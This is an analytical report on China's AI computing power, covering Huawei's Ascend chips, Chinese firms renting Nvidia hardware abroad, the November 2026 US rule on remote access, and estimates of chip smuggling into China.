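By total processing performance (TPP), Nvidia's B300 is seven times as powerful as Huawei's 950DT, and Nvidia's Rubin is more than 17 times as powerful. Epoch AI and McGuire both forecast a roughly 17-fold gap for 2027. Huawei has since brought the 960DT's release forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. If the chip ships on time and in quantity, the gap with Rubin will fall to about ninefold.

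The later scores somewhat overstate the performance of Huawei's chips because they are based on 4-bit arithmetic. For example, the 960PR has twice the TPP of the 960DT but the same 8-bit speed. In 2029, the 980 would run at 7.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, about 3.6 times the speed of an H100.

Huawei's Ascend 950DT trails the B300 by less in memory bandwidth than in computing power. It has half the B300's bandwidth, and at an assumed price of $20,000, against roughly $40,000 for the B300, it provides the same bandwidth per dollar. Computing power costs about 3.4 times as much on the 950DT. If its software works well, the 950DT is therefore a more reasonable purchase than its TPP suggests for jobs limited mainly by memory bandwidth, such as decode.

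Huawei's CANN software still trails Nvidia's CUDA, but the Ascend 950 helps a little because, unlike earlier Ascends, it can run code organized the way CUDA does it. Epoch AI expects CANN to improve as Chinese developers run more work on Ascend chips and report the faults they find. Nvidia improved CUDA the same way, but its customers had much more hardware to test it on.

### Linking thousands of chips

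Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, and any chip can exchange data with any other at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 in Nvidia's 72-chip system. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 systems built from 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each has 384 chips, together they contain more than 384,000.

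The successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is designed for up to 8,192 chips. At that size Huawei cannot connect every pair of chips at full speed, so it arranges them in levels, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a group and eight groups to a system. Nearby chips communicate quickly, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei advertises about 1 terabyte a second per chip in each direction, which is how fast a chip can send data into the network. The speed between two distant chips may be much lower.

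Programmers therefore have to keep heavy traffic between neighboring chips. Mixture-of-experts models suit this constraint. Such a model consists of many sub-networks and sends each piece of text to only a few of them, so a large system can spread the sub-networks over many chips. Huawei found that 96% of the resulting messages are only two bytes long, so the bandwidth of the links matters less.

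This approach uses more power and is less reliable. To match one 72-chip B300 rack on paper, Huawei needs about 500 of its 950DTs, plus more switches and optical links, all of which draw power and can break. If each chip and its connections fail once every five years on average, a group of 72 has a failure about every 25 days, and a group of 500 about every four days. Chips work in step during training, so one failure can stop the whole job until engineers restart it. The extra power is probably easier for China to handle than the failures, since McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation.

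Large systems also use up scarce chips. Epoch AI estimates 320,000 of the 950DT chips for 2026, enough for only 39 SuperPoDs at the full size of 8,192 chips. Huawei has described the system's commercial use as large-scale, but Tom's Hardware notes that the one it displayed in July had 1,024 accelerator cards. Huawei has not published test results from a full system, so 8,192 chips is still a design limit, and outsiders cannot tell how well that many chips work together.

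### Whether Chinese models are trained on Ascend

Chinese developers run models on Ascend chips much more often than they train them there. In the best-documented training attempt, DeepSeek could not complete a run for its R2 model on Ascend, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek also used Western hardware to generate most of its output.

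The situation has changed since then, though it is hard to say how much. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to power training runs. CEIAS found in June 2026 that Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia for training. In September, Huawei said that tests of the 950DT had gone well and that it expected many Chinese developers to start training on it in 2027, which suggests few were doing so yet. None of these sources names a leading model trained entirely on Ascend.

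Supply explains part of this. Epoch AI expects half of 2026's Ascend chips to be 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training, and Huawei admits that it cannot meet domestic demand.

### Chips counted and computing power counted

IDC counted 2.008 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them (34%) and Huawei 572,000 (28%). T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

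Forecasts for all of 2026 differ. Global Times cites a TrendForce forecast of 5 million high-end AI chips, up 83% from 2025. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end chips for cloud data centers, more than half of them Huawei's. The two firms may be counting different chips. TrendForce's 5 million probably excludes Nvidia's chips, because Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) gives 83% as TrendForce's growth rate for chips by Chinese companies. But by IDC's count, companies other than Nvidia shipped at most 1.33 million chips in the first half, so they would have to ship almost three times as many in the second half to reach 5 million. If the forecast does include foreign chips, it is consistent with IDC's expectation that the market will grow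 19% from about 4 million chips in 2025.

The firms also disagree about Nvidia's market share. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese chips will take nearly 90% of the high-end market in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with IDC's 34% share for Nvidia. Hardly any H200s had arrived by July, so nearly all of IDC's 678,000 Nvidia chips must be other models. IDC did not name the models or say whether it had included smuggled chips.

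Nvidia's share of the computing power supplied to China depends heavily on which models its 678,000 chips were. Huawei's average Ascend in 2026 is worth about 0.6 H100s. If all of Nvidia's chips were H20s, worth 0.15 H100s each, Huawei supplied more than three times as much computing power in China as Nvidia did. If they were all smuggled B300s, worth about 2.4 H100s each on 8-bit arithmetic, Nvidia supplied almost five times as much as Huawei. Neither extreme is likely, but both are consistent with IDC's unit count.

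The gap is just as large worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips average almost four H100-equivalents each, for a total of 23 million, and the combined computing power of Huawei's chips is less than 4% of that.

Other estimates of computing power are also in single-digit percentages. McGuire put Huawei below 3% of Nvidia in a median case for 2026 and at 4% in an aggressive one that assumed 2 million chips. The Institute for Progress's estimate is lower, at 1% to 2%, partly because it compares all of China's output with all of America's, which includes chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. All three comparisons use peak speeds, and weak software probably makes Huawei's real share smaller still. Huawei's share is larger when measured by memory bandwidth. If it used only Chinese HBM, it would ship about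 1.4% of Nvidia's bandwidth in 2026, compared with roughly 0.5% of its computing power.

Even a small share can be a lot of computing. In theory, Huawei's 2026 output would be enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in about twelve days, but Huawei spreads its chips among many customers.

### After the stockpile

Epoch AI expects the hoarded HBM to run out during 2026. Chips that use it make up more than a third of Huawei's computing power this year, so output could fall in 2027 unless Chinese or smuggled memory replaces it. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to reach 55,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 a year later. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would then make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. If smugglers supplied ten times as much memory, which Epoch AI calls implausible, the share would rise to about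 11%.

Memory should limit Huawei less as CXMT grows. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from about three times to nine over those years. The HBM controls therefore restrict Huawei most today, but the older lithography controls will restrict it more by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's optimistic case has Huawei making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

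Huawei hopes to get around the lithography limit by stacking one layer of logic on another, which it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone processors and plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030. Large dies make stacking much harder because both layers have to work. In Epoch AI's phone-chip example, about half of two-layer stacks would work, compared with about one in a hundred for dies of 800 square millimeters.

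## Renting computing power abroad

By one estimate, Chinese companies rent roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents in other countries, more than the 880,000 or so that Huawei is on course to make in 2026. The rented chips can include Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the US government does not license for export to China. Customers use the chips over a network and never receive them, an arrangement called remote access. US rules did little to restrict remote access until November 19, 2026, when a rule aimed at it took effect.

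### Why renting was open

BIS wrote its limits on AI chips to cover shipments, but when a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia, no chip crosses the Chinese border. The developer's engineers send code and training data over a network, train the model on the chips in Malaysia, and download it as a file.

For nearly twenty years BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's advice that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR". BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology.

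In October 2023 BIS began requiring a license to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, so a Chinese company could no longer freely buy H100s for its own data center in Malaysia. BIS did not mention renting, and companies took the rule to cover ownership only. Chip imports then rose in countries near China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of the most advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review (2026). Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, but operators could also rent them to Chinese customers without moving them.

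The Biden administration took limited steps against cloud access in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. At the same time, BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains AI models for Chinese firms was now a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Sellers are supposed to look into red flags before they ship. Renting for commercial purposes carried more legal risk after the warning, but it continued.

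Renting gives a Chinese developer access to better chips than it could legally buy, in large clusters that someone else has already built, without paying the billions of dollars that a big cluster costs up front. But the developer keeps none of the chips when the lease ends, so a control on renting can take effect within months.

### Landlords, operators and tenants

A typical arrangement involves three companies. A landlord provides the building, power and cooling. A cloud company installs Nvidia servers there, which it can import more easily than a Chinese firm could. A Chinese company then rents computing time, and its engineers log in from China. Many of the cloud companies are small specialists, known as neoclouds, but some are large American firms. The landlord and the cloud company can also be the same firm.

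Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* reports that DayOne, a Singapore company, rented 18 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia to Speedmatrix, a unit of the neocloud Megaspeed, which US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed also gave Chinese customers remote access to Nvidia chips. If Speedmatrix's servers matched the computing power per megawatt of xAI's Colossus 2, 18 megawatts would provide the equivalent of about 21,000 H100s.

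The largest known sites are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data to add up the computing power at foreign sites whose tenants are probably Chinese. About 94% of it was in three Johor data centers: DayOne's Nusajaya and Kempas sites, and the MY06 site of Bridge Data Centres, which the investment firm Bain Capital owns. Most of the rest was at a site that the American cloud company Oracle uses on the Indonesian island of Batam. Together, the Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

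DayOne began as the international affiliate of the Chinese data center operator GDS and has since brought in investors such as SoftBank's Vision Fund. In October it had 30 billion ringgit (about $7.3 billion) in bank financing for Johor, and the capacity it bills for had passed 1 gigawatt (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*). DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer, which it describes as a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform. ChinaTalk thinks the customer is ByteDance. The revenue share is not a direct measure of the customer's use of AI chips, because Malaysian data centers also run ordinary social-media and shopping apps.

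SemiAnalysis reports that ByteDance is also Oracle's largest customer. Their biggest shared cluster, in Southeast Asia, may have reached the equivalent of 250,000 B300s in the summer of 2026. That would be about 600,000 H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic, half of what ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese companies rent.

ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for licenses to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to records the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November. BIS returned every application without acting on it. BIS normally refuses to license chips for Chinese-owned data centers abroad, so until November a Chinese company could rent a chip in Johor that it had almost no chance of getting a license to own there.

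Tencent had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years. Oracle canceled the lease in early November after US officials expressed concern, although BIS had not yet published its rule on renting. Earlier in the year, BIS had approved the sale of 150,000 chips to Tencent for use in China. The officials may have objected more to the lease than to the sale because a lease can include Blackwell chips, whereas the chips approved for sale were older models.

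The White House has named one model trained on computing power rented abroad. It said the Chinese developer Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand. If so, the count of known sites is incomplete, because nearly all the computing power it covers is in Malaysia and Indonesia.

Less direct evidence of training on restricted chips comes from Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who analyzed leading Chinese models and found signs of Blackwell chips in six of them, from four developers. Chinese companies can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them. The signs he found cannot distinguish renting from smuggling, so they support the view that Chinese developers train on restricted chips but do not show how much of that training uses rented ones.

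### How much computing power China rents

In November 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's computing power. The Institute for Progress puts the share at 23%. ChinaTalk's estimate rises to a third when it counts only computing power that could train the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than most chips inside China. It estimates that these rented clusters total roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

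In April, ChinaTalk estimated that rented computing power made up more than a third of all Chinese computing power. The rented amount changed much less than the share, from about 1 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's earlier simulation to 1.2 million, so most of the fall in the share must come from a higher count of the chips inside China. The later estimate, with 1.2 million as a fifth of the total, implies a total of about 6 million, while the earlier figures imply a total below 3 million. China could hardly have added 3 million H100-equivalents in seven months, given Huawei's output and the small number of H200 deliveries, so much of the difference probably reflects changes in ChinaTalk's method.

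*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is the capacity that cloud companies have left after renting to American AI developers, since Chinese customers could be using it. If press reports are accurate, the true figure is more likely to be near the lower bound, according to the essay. The range is wide mainly because cloud companies disclose so little about their customers.

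Forecasts of electricity use offer a rough check. Before the new rule, SemiAnalysis predicted that overseas leasing by China's large internet companies would double by 2029 to nearly 4 gigawatts. That implies about 2 gigawatts today, enough for about 2.3 million H100-equivalents if every site were as efficient as Colossus 2. Many sites are older, and some of the space holds ordinary servers, so a total of 1.2 million is plausible. By comparison, ChinaTalk expects American data centers to have 56 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026.

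In April ChinaTalk argued that the US government could not know how China uses rented chips without requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. In August the news site The Information reported that the Commerce Department was working on a rule for rented chips, according to Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule* (2026). BIS released the rule in mid-November.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

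The interim final rule has three parts that bear on renting, one of them a new reading of the 2023 rule.

| Control | In force since | When a license is required |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | November 19, 2026 | The chips are for a foreign data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China or similar countries |
| Chips "for an entity" | 2023, as BIS now reads it | Such a company buys the chips, or uses more than half of a data center's computing power remotely |
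| Shipments to five countries | November 19, 2026 | Advanced AI chips are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil |

"Similar countries" here means Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). Apart from China, the group includes Russia, Iran and North Korea.

**The threshold.** BIS adds up the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips that a data center makes available to these companies. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit corresponds to

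12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

National Law Review calculates that 574 of AMD's MI325X chips or 223 of Nvidia's B300s would also reach the limit, which is less than half of the 26,900,000 TPP a year that a customer could have received without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule.

No one could train a frontier model on 758 H100s, since training Grok 4 on them would take 37 years. The chips could still run a finished model for a modest number of users, or train a small one. A Chinese company could also rent just under the limit at several unconnected data centers, which would help it run models but not carry out a single large training run.

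BIS made it harder to split a training run across separate sites by counting "linked data centers" together. These are sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them, according to National Law Review.

The limit covers customers headquartered in China and customers anywhere whose ultimate parent is, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese. BIS also expects data centers to check for indirect ownership and control, and explained that it wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. Holland & Knight reads this as a broader test than ownership alone.

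**Checking the customer's customers.** Suppose a server maker sells 1,000 B300s to a cloud company in Japan that plans to rent them all to a software firm in Singapore.

1. The server maker has to get the results of the cloud company's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls the Singapore firm.
2. If the cloud company refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the server maker knew of a forbidden use. The server maker must resolve the doubt or apply for a license before shipping.
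3. The Singapore firm's work counts toward the limit if its ultimate parent is Chinese. It also counts if the firm is independent but trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.
4. If the checks find no such connection, the server maker can ship without a license, but it must warn the cloud company that a later change of use could require one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes this duty to notify.
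5. If the cloud company later decides to rent the same chips to ByteDance, the cloud company itself needs a license, even though the chips stay where they are.

The duties in the last step also apply to data center operators that had no part in importing the chips. American companies that run data centers abroad are not exempt from the limit on renting, according to WilmerHale.

An operator that was already renting significant computing power to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, if it wants to continue. BIS will consider each application individually but has not said what factors will decide them. It expects about a hundred more applications a year.

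**The recommender exemption.** Operators that report the arrangement to BIS do not need a license for computing power that customers use only for a "commercial recommender system". These systems rank, filter or suggest products and content, such as the next video in an app. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose short-video apps depend on recommendations. A cluster that trains a recommender system can also train a language model, and someone outside the data center would have trouble telling which it was training. ChinaTalk quotes Chris McGuire as saying that a broad reading could make the exemption "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

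Exporting advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a license whoever the user is, because BIS sees a heightened risk that chips sent there will end up with forbidden buyers. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS will consider how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates on enforcement. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt as long as the supplier reports the quantity, TPP and parties for these shipments every month. An American cloud company can therefore still bring B300s into Johor without a license, but it needs one to rent more than a small cluster of them to Tencent.

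Chinese companies can still rent American chips in data centers inside the United States. BIS regulates exports, and a chip delivered to a data center in Virginia has not left the country. The rule refers to foreign data centers throughout, although ChinaTalk expects the government to address domestic rentals. Washington can inspect a data center in Virginia more easily than one in Johor, but until it writes a rule for domestic rentals, displaced tenants can move to American data centers.

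### Whether BIS had the authority

The legal difficulty comes from BIS's own past positions. For years it told companies that providing computing capacity was not an export. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. WilmerHale takes that support as an apparent sign that BIS thought it lacked this power.

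The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Senators from both parties back a companion bill, but the Senate has not passed it, and the legislation will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The Carnegie Endowment reports that industry groups and foreign governments are wary of giving the US government such broad power over an international service.

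BIS (2026) presented the rule as aligning controls on remote access with existing controls on shipments. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's description of the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". The strength of this justification depends on where the chips are when BIS steps in.

The argument is strong for new shipments. BIS requires a license to send a chip to a certain kind of data center, and it has long restricted exports according to their use, as with the 2022 control on parts for Chinese supercomputers.

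Chips that are already abroad are harder to cover. BIS says a switch from a permitted use to a forbidden one counts as a transfer within the country, which the EAR have always regulated. But if an operator replaces a Japanese tenant with a Chinese one, the chips keep the same owner and stay in the same building. Anyone who thinks a transfer requires the item to change hands will see a rule against the new tenant as regulation of a service.

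BIS's case is weakest for leases that began before the rule, because they involve no new shipment and no change of use. WilmerHale points out that BIS requires a license to continue such leases but does not identify the prohibition that the license would lift.

BIS has partly addressed this by saying that some of these leases were illegal all along. It now says that the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, as well as chips sent to one. That includes chips exported on behalf of a company that would remotely use more than half of the data center's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

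The wording partly supports BIS's reading, because "for" is broader than "to". If the rule covered only the company that received the chips, a Chinese firm could have had a foreign partner take delivery on its behalf. But BIS did not publicly take this position during the three years when Southeast Asian operators built large clusters for Chinese customers, and in 2025 it described such business as a red flag, not a violation. National Law Review treats the new reading as a retroactive ban.

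Even if BIS is right, its reading does not cover every lease. A seller needed a license if it shipped chips knowing that ByteDance would use 60% of a data center, but the renting would not have triggered that requirement if the seller expected ByteDance to use 40%. Nvidia seems to have applied a similar rule. Earlier in November, it told data center operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

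### How long a delay the rule could cause

ChinaTalk built a model that measures the rule's effect in months of compute delay. A three-month delay means China reaches in June the computing power it would otherwise have reached in March. The model counts chips in clusters of more than 2,000, whether in China or abroad, because frontier training needs large clusters.

For every 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule actually stops, China's supply for frontier training falls behind by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk calls this percentage the rule's reach. It depends on how much of the rented computing power the rule legally covers, how many licenses BIS grants and how much gets around the rule illegally. As an illustration, suppose the rule covers 95% of rented computing power, BIS approves a fifth of that, and 30% of the remainder leaks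 through:

0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 53%

The rule would then delay China by about six months. If BIS approved half of the applications and half of the rest leaked, the rule's reach would be about 24% and the delay less than three months. These inputs are only examples, but they show how much the delay depends on decisions BIS has yet to make. Uncertainty about reach accounts for about half of the spread in ChinaTalk's own results.

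According to ChinaTalk, the rule legally covers nearly all of the visible rented clusters that could train frontier models, so licensing and leakage matter more than the rule's wording. The main threat to this coverage is a broad reading of the exemption for recommender systems.

The model's result also depends on an assumption about how much computing power Chinese companies would have rented without the rule. The rule takes away more if that market would have grown faster or for longer, and forecasts to 2028 are uncertain. Companies that lose access will also look for replacements. If the reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong exist and Beijing lets them into the mainland, they would replace half of the 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents. Chinese companies could also rent in the United States while that remains legal.

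ChinaTalk expects the gap between Chinese models and the leading ones to be narrower than the gap in computing power, because developers who follow can learn from those ahead of them, train on the output of better models (a method called distillation) or use stolen model files. They would still need chips to run the resulting models for customers, and the threshold is low enough to cover large deployments.

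### Enforcement and the first contracts

BIS cannot switch off chips in Johor, so its main threat against an operator that ignores the February deadline is to refuse it future exports. This matters to companies that plan to expand, as most of these operators do, but much less to one that already has all the chips it wants. The Commerce Department can also add companies to the Entity List. It has said that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions.

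BIS will learn about most tenants from the operators' own checks. These checks are least reliable when a Chinese company rents through one or more intermediaries, and the investigation of Megaspeed suggests that this already happens. Operators also have little reason to look hard for the true owner of a customer that pays on time, although the presumption against data centers that cannot answer questions gives them some.

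The US government was divided over the rule. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. Enforcement falls to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has been accused of stalling a crackdown on chip diversion. ChinaTalk's doubts grew a week later, when President Trump pressured Nvidia's board into bringing back Jensen Huang, who had stepped down as chief executive in November over the Megaspeed affair.

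The first contracts to end involved Megaspeed. On November 24, the US government put the company and six related entities on the Entity List. DayOne began contacting its lenders the same day and has told banks that it will formally end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days, the same period that the new rule gives operators to get a license. The blacklisting is probably a more direct cause than the rule. The 18 megawatts involved are less than 2% of the capacity that DayOne bills for, so its business with the short-video company will be a much better measure of the rule's effect.

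Governments in the region have also begun to act. Malaysia's investment agency is telling data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven blacklisted entities, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysian data centers will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If the disclosures are accurate, officials could check whether power use matches the number of chips imported.

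Analysts expect new projects to change sooner than existing ones. *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that an analyst at RHB Investment Bank expects chip orders for Malaysian data centers under construction or close to a contract to remain largely intact for six to twelve months. Kenanga Investment Bank expects demand to shift toward American customers and operators without links to China.

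Lenders may enforce the rules more quickly than BIS. When Bridge removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February, American banks that had lent to the business tightened their loan documents to protect themselves if a tenant broke US law. DayOne has paused a multibillion-dollar US share offering. People familiar with the matter told Hindustan Times that the company may try again in 2027, but that investors will first want it to cut every link to Megaspeed.

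## Smuggled and diverted chips

Smugglers bring chips into China in breach of US export law, whereas Chinese companies that rent computing power use chips that stay abroad. Smuggling usually starts with diversion, in which a company outside China buys servers as if for its own use and sends them on. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The true number could be less than half or more than double the estimate, because nobody can count undetected smuggling.

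A smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and reach a user in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) therefore combines two estimates, one based on known diversions and the other on the market inside China.

### Known diversions

Epoch AI collected 2024 and 2025 allegations of chip smuggling and diversion from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nine-tenths of the computing power.

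| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | Indictment |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | Press reports |
| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 | Court cases and press reports |

Very little of this is proven. In one of the smaller cases, a plea deal supports the belief that 1,776 H100s reached China.

To get from allegations to a total, Epoch AI has to correct for false or exaggerated reports and for smuggling that nobody has reported. In simplified form:

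*T* = *A* × *r* ÷ *d*

Here *A* is the computing power allegedly diverted, after allowing for chips that may never have reached China, *r* is the accuracy of the reports, and *d* is the share of all diversion that investigators or journalists have noticed. Epoch AI gives each a range of plausible values and samples from the ranges many times to see how widely the results vary.

The middle values show how the method works. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. The middle of each range brings *A* to about 190,000. With *r* at 80% and *d* at 25%:

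190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The full simulation has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, *d*, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%. The same calculation gives 190,000 at a rate of 80% and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion, of which about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, at 33%. It reasons that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals. Chip smuggling may not resemble tax evasion in this respect, so the most important number in the estimate is close to a guess.

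### Chips for sale in China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so dealers can look for customers openly, which lets reporters count them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips between April and July 2025, while the H20 was under a new license requirement.

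Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, a method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The geometric midpoints of those ranges, about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips, give roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 18% of smuggled chips never pass through dealers whom reporters could find, which raises the estimate to about 144,000.

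Over both years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The interval is wide because reporters found dealers who sold dozens of chips a month and others who filled orders for thousands.

Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the known diversions. The result is the median of 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than that of either estimate, but averaging alone would narrow it. Several cases also appear in both estimates, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than this interval. Even within it, smuggling could have supplied anywhere from about a fifth to more than half of China's AI computing power.

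Other estimates are lower but fall well inside Epoch AI's range. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and adding ChinaTalk's projection for 2025 brings the total to about 452,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method. Epoch AI reaches a higher total mainly because it assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

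### The gap in the trade records

Customs data provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on prosecutors or dealers. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports there. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the pattern as consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips smuggled through Malaysia. Smugglers have a strong reason to mislead officials in the exporting country but probably little to hide from Chinese customs.

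If the missing $3.2 billion were all AI servers priced like those in the Super Micro case, it would come to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. Part of the gap may not reflect chip smuggling. Customs agencies often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by their next stop, so a Malaysian server that travels through Hong Kong can appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips.

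C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reached a similar view from six months of public government records. It counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diversion.

### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against three men linked to Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The men are a co-founder and board member, a manager in the company's Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they are charged with conspiring to violate export law, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Fortune (2026) reported the company's statement that the indictment named neither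 Super Micro nor its chief executive.

Prosecutors allege that the defendants directed a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1," to order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Company-1 claimed to be the final user, and false records helped the orders get through Super Micro's internal approval.

The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers ended up in China, but they give a value only for those that went there between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million. The defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted.

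The prosecutors' account also suggests that inspections can be deceived. They allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, and used some of them again for a Commerce Department inspection. If so, one of Super Micro's founders was working against the company's own compliance staff. Officials did become suspicious, since BIS put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment.

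### The Megaspeed investigation

There is less public evidence against Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that rented space from DayOne in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion or more, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia counted servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 processors at the company's sites. Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 missing chips is the difference between those two numbers.

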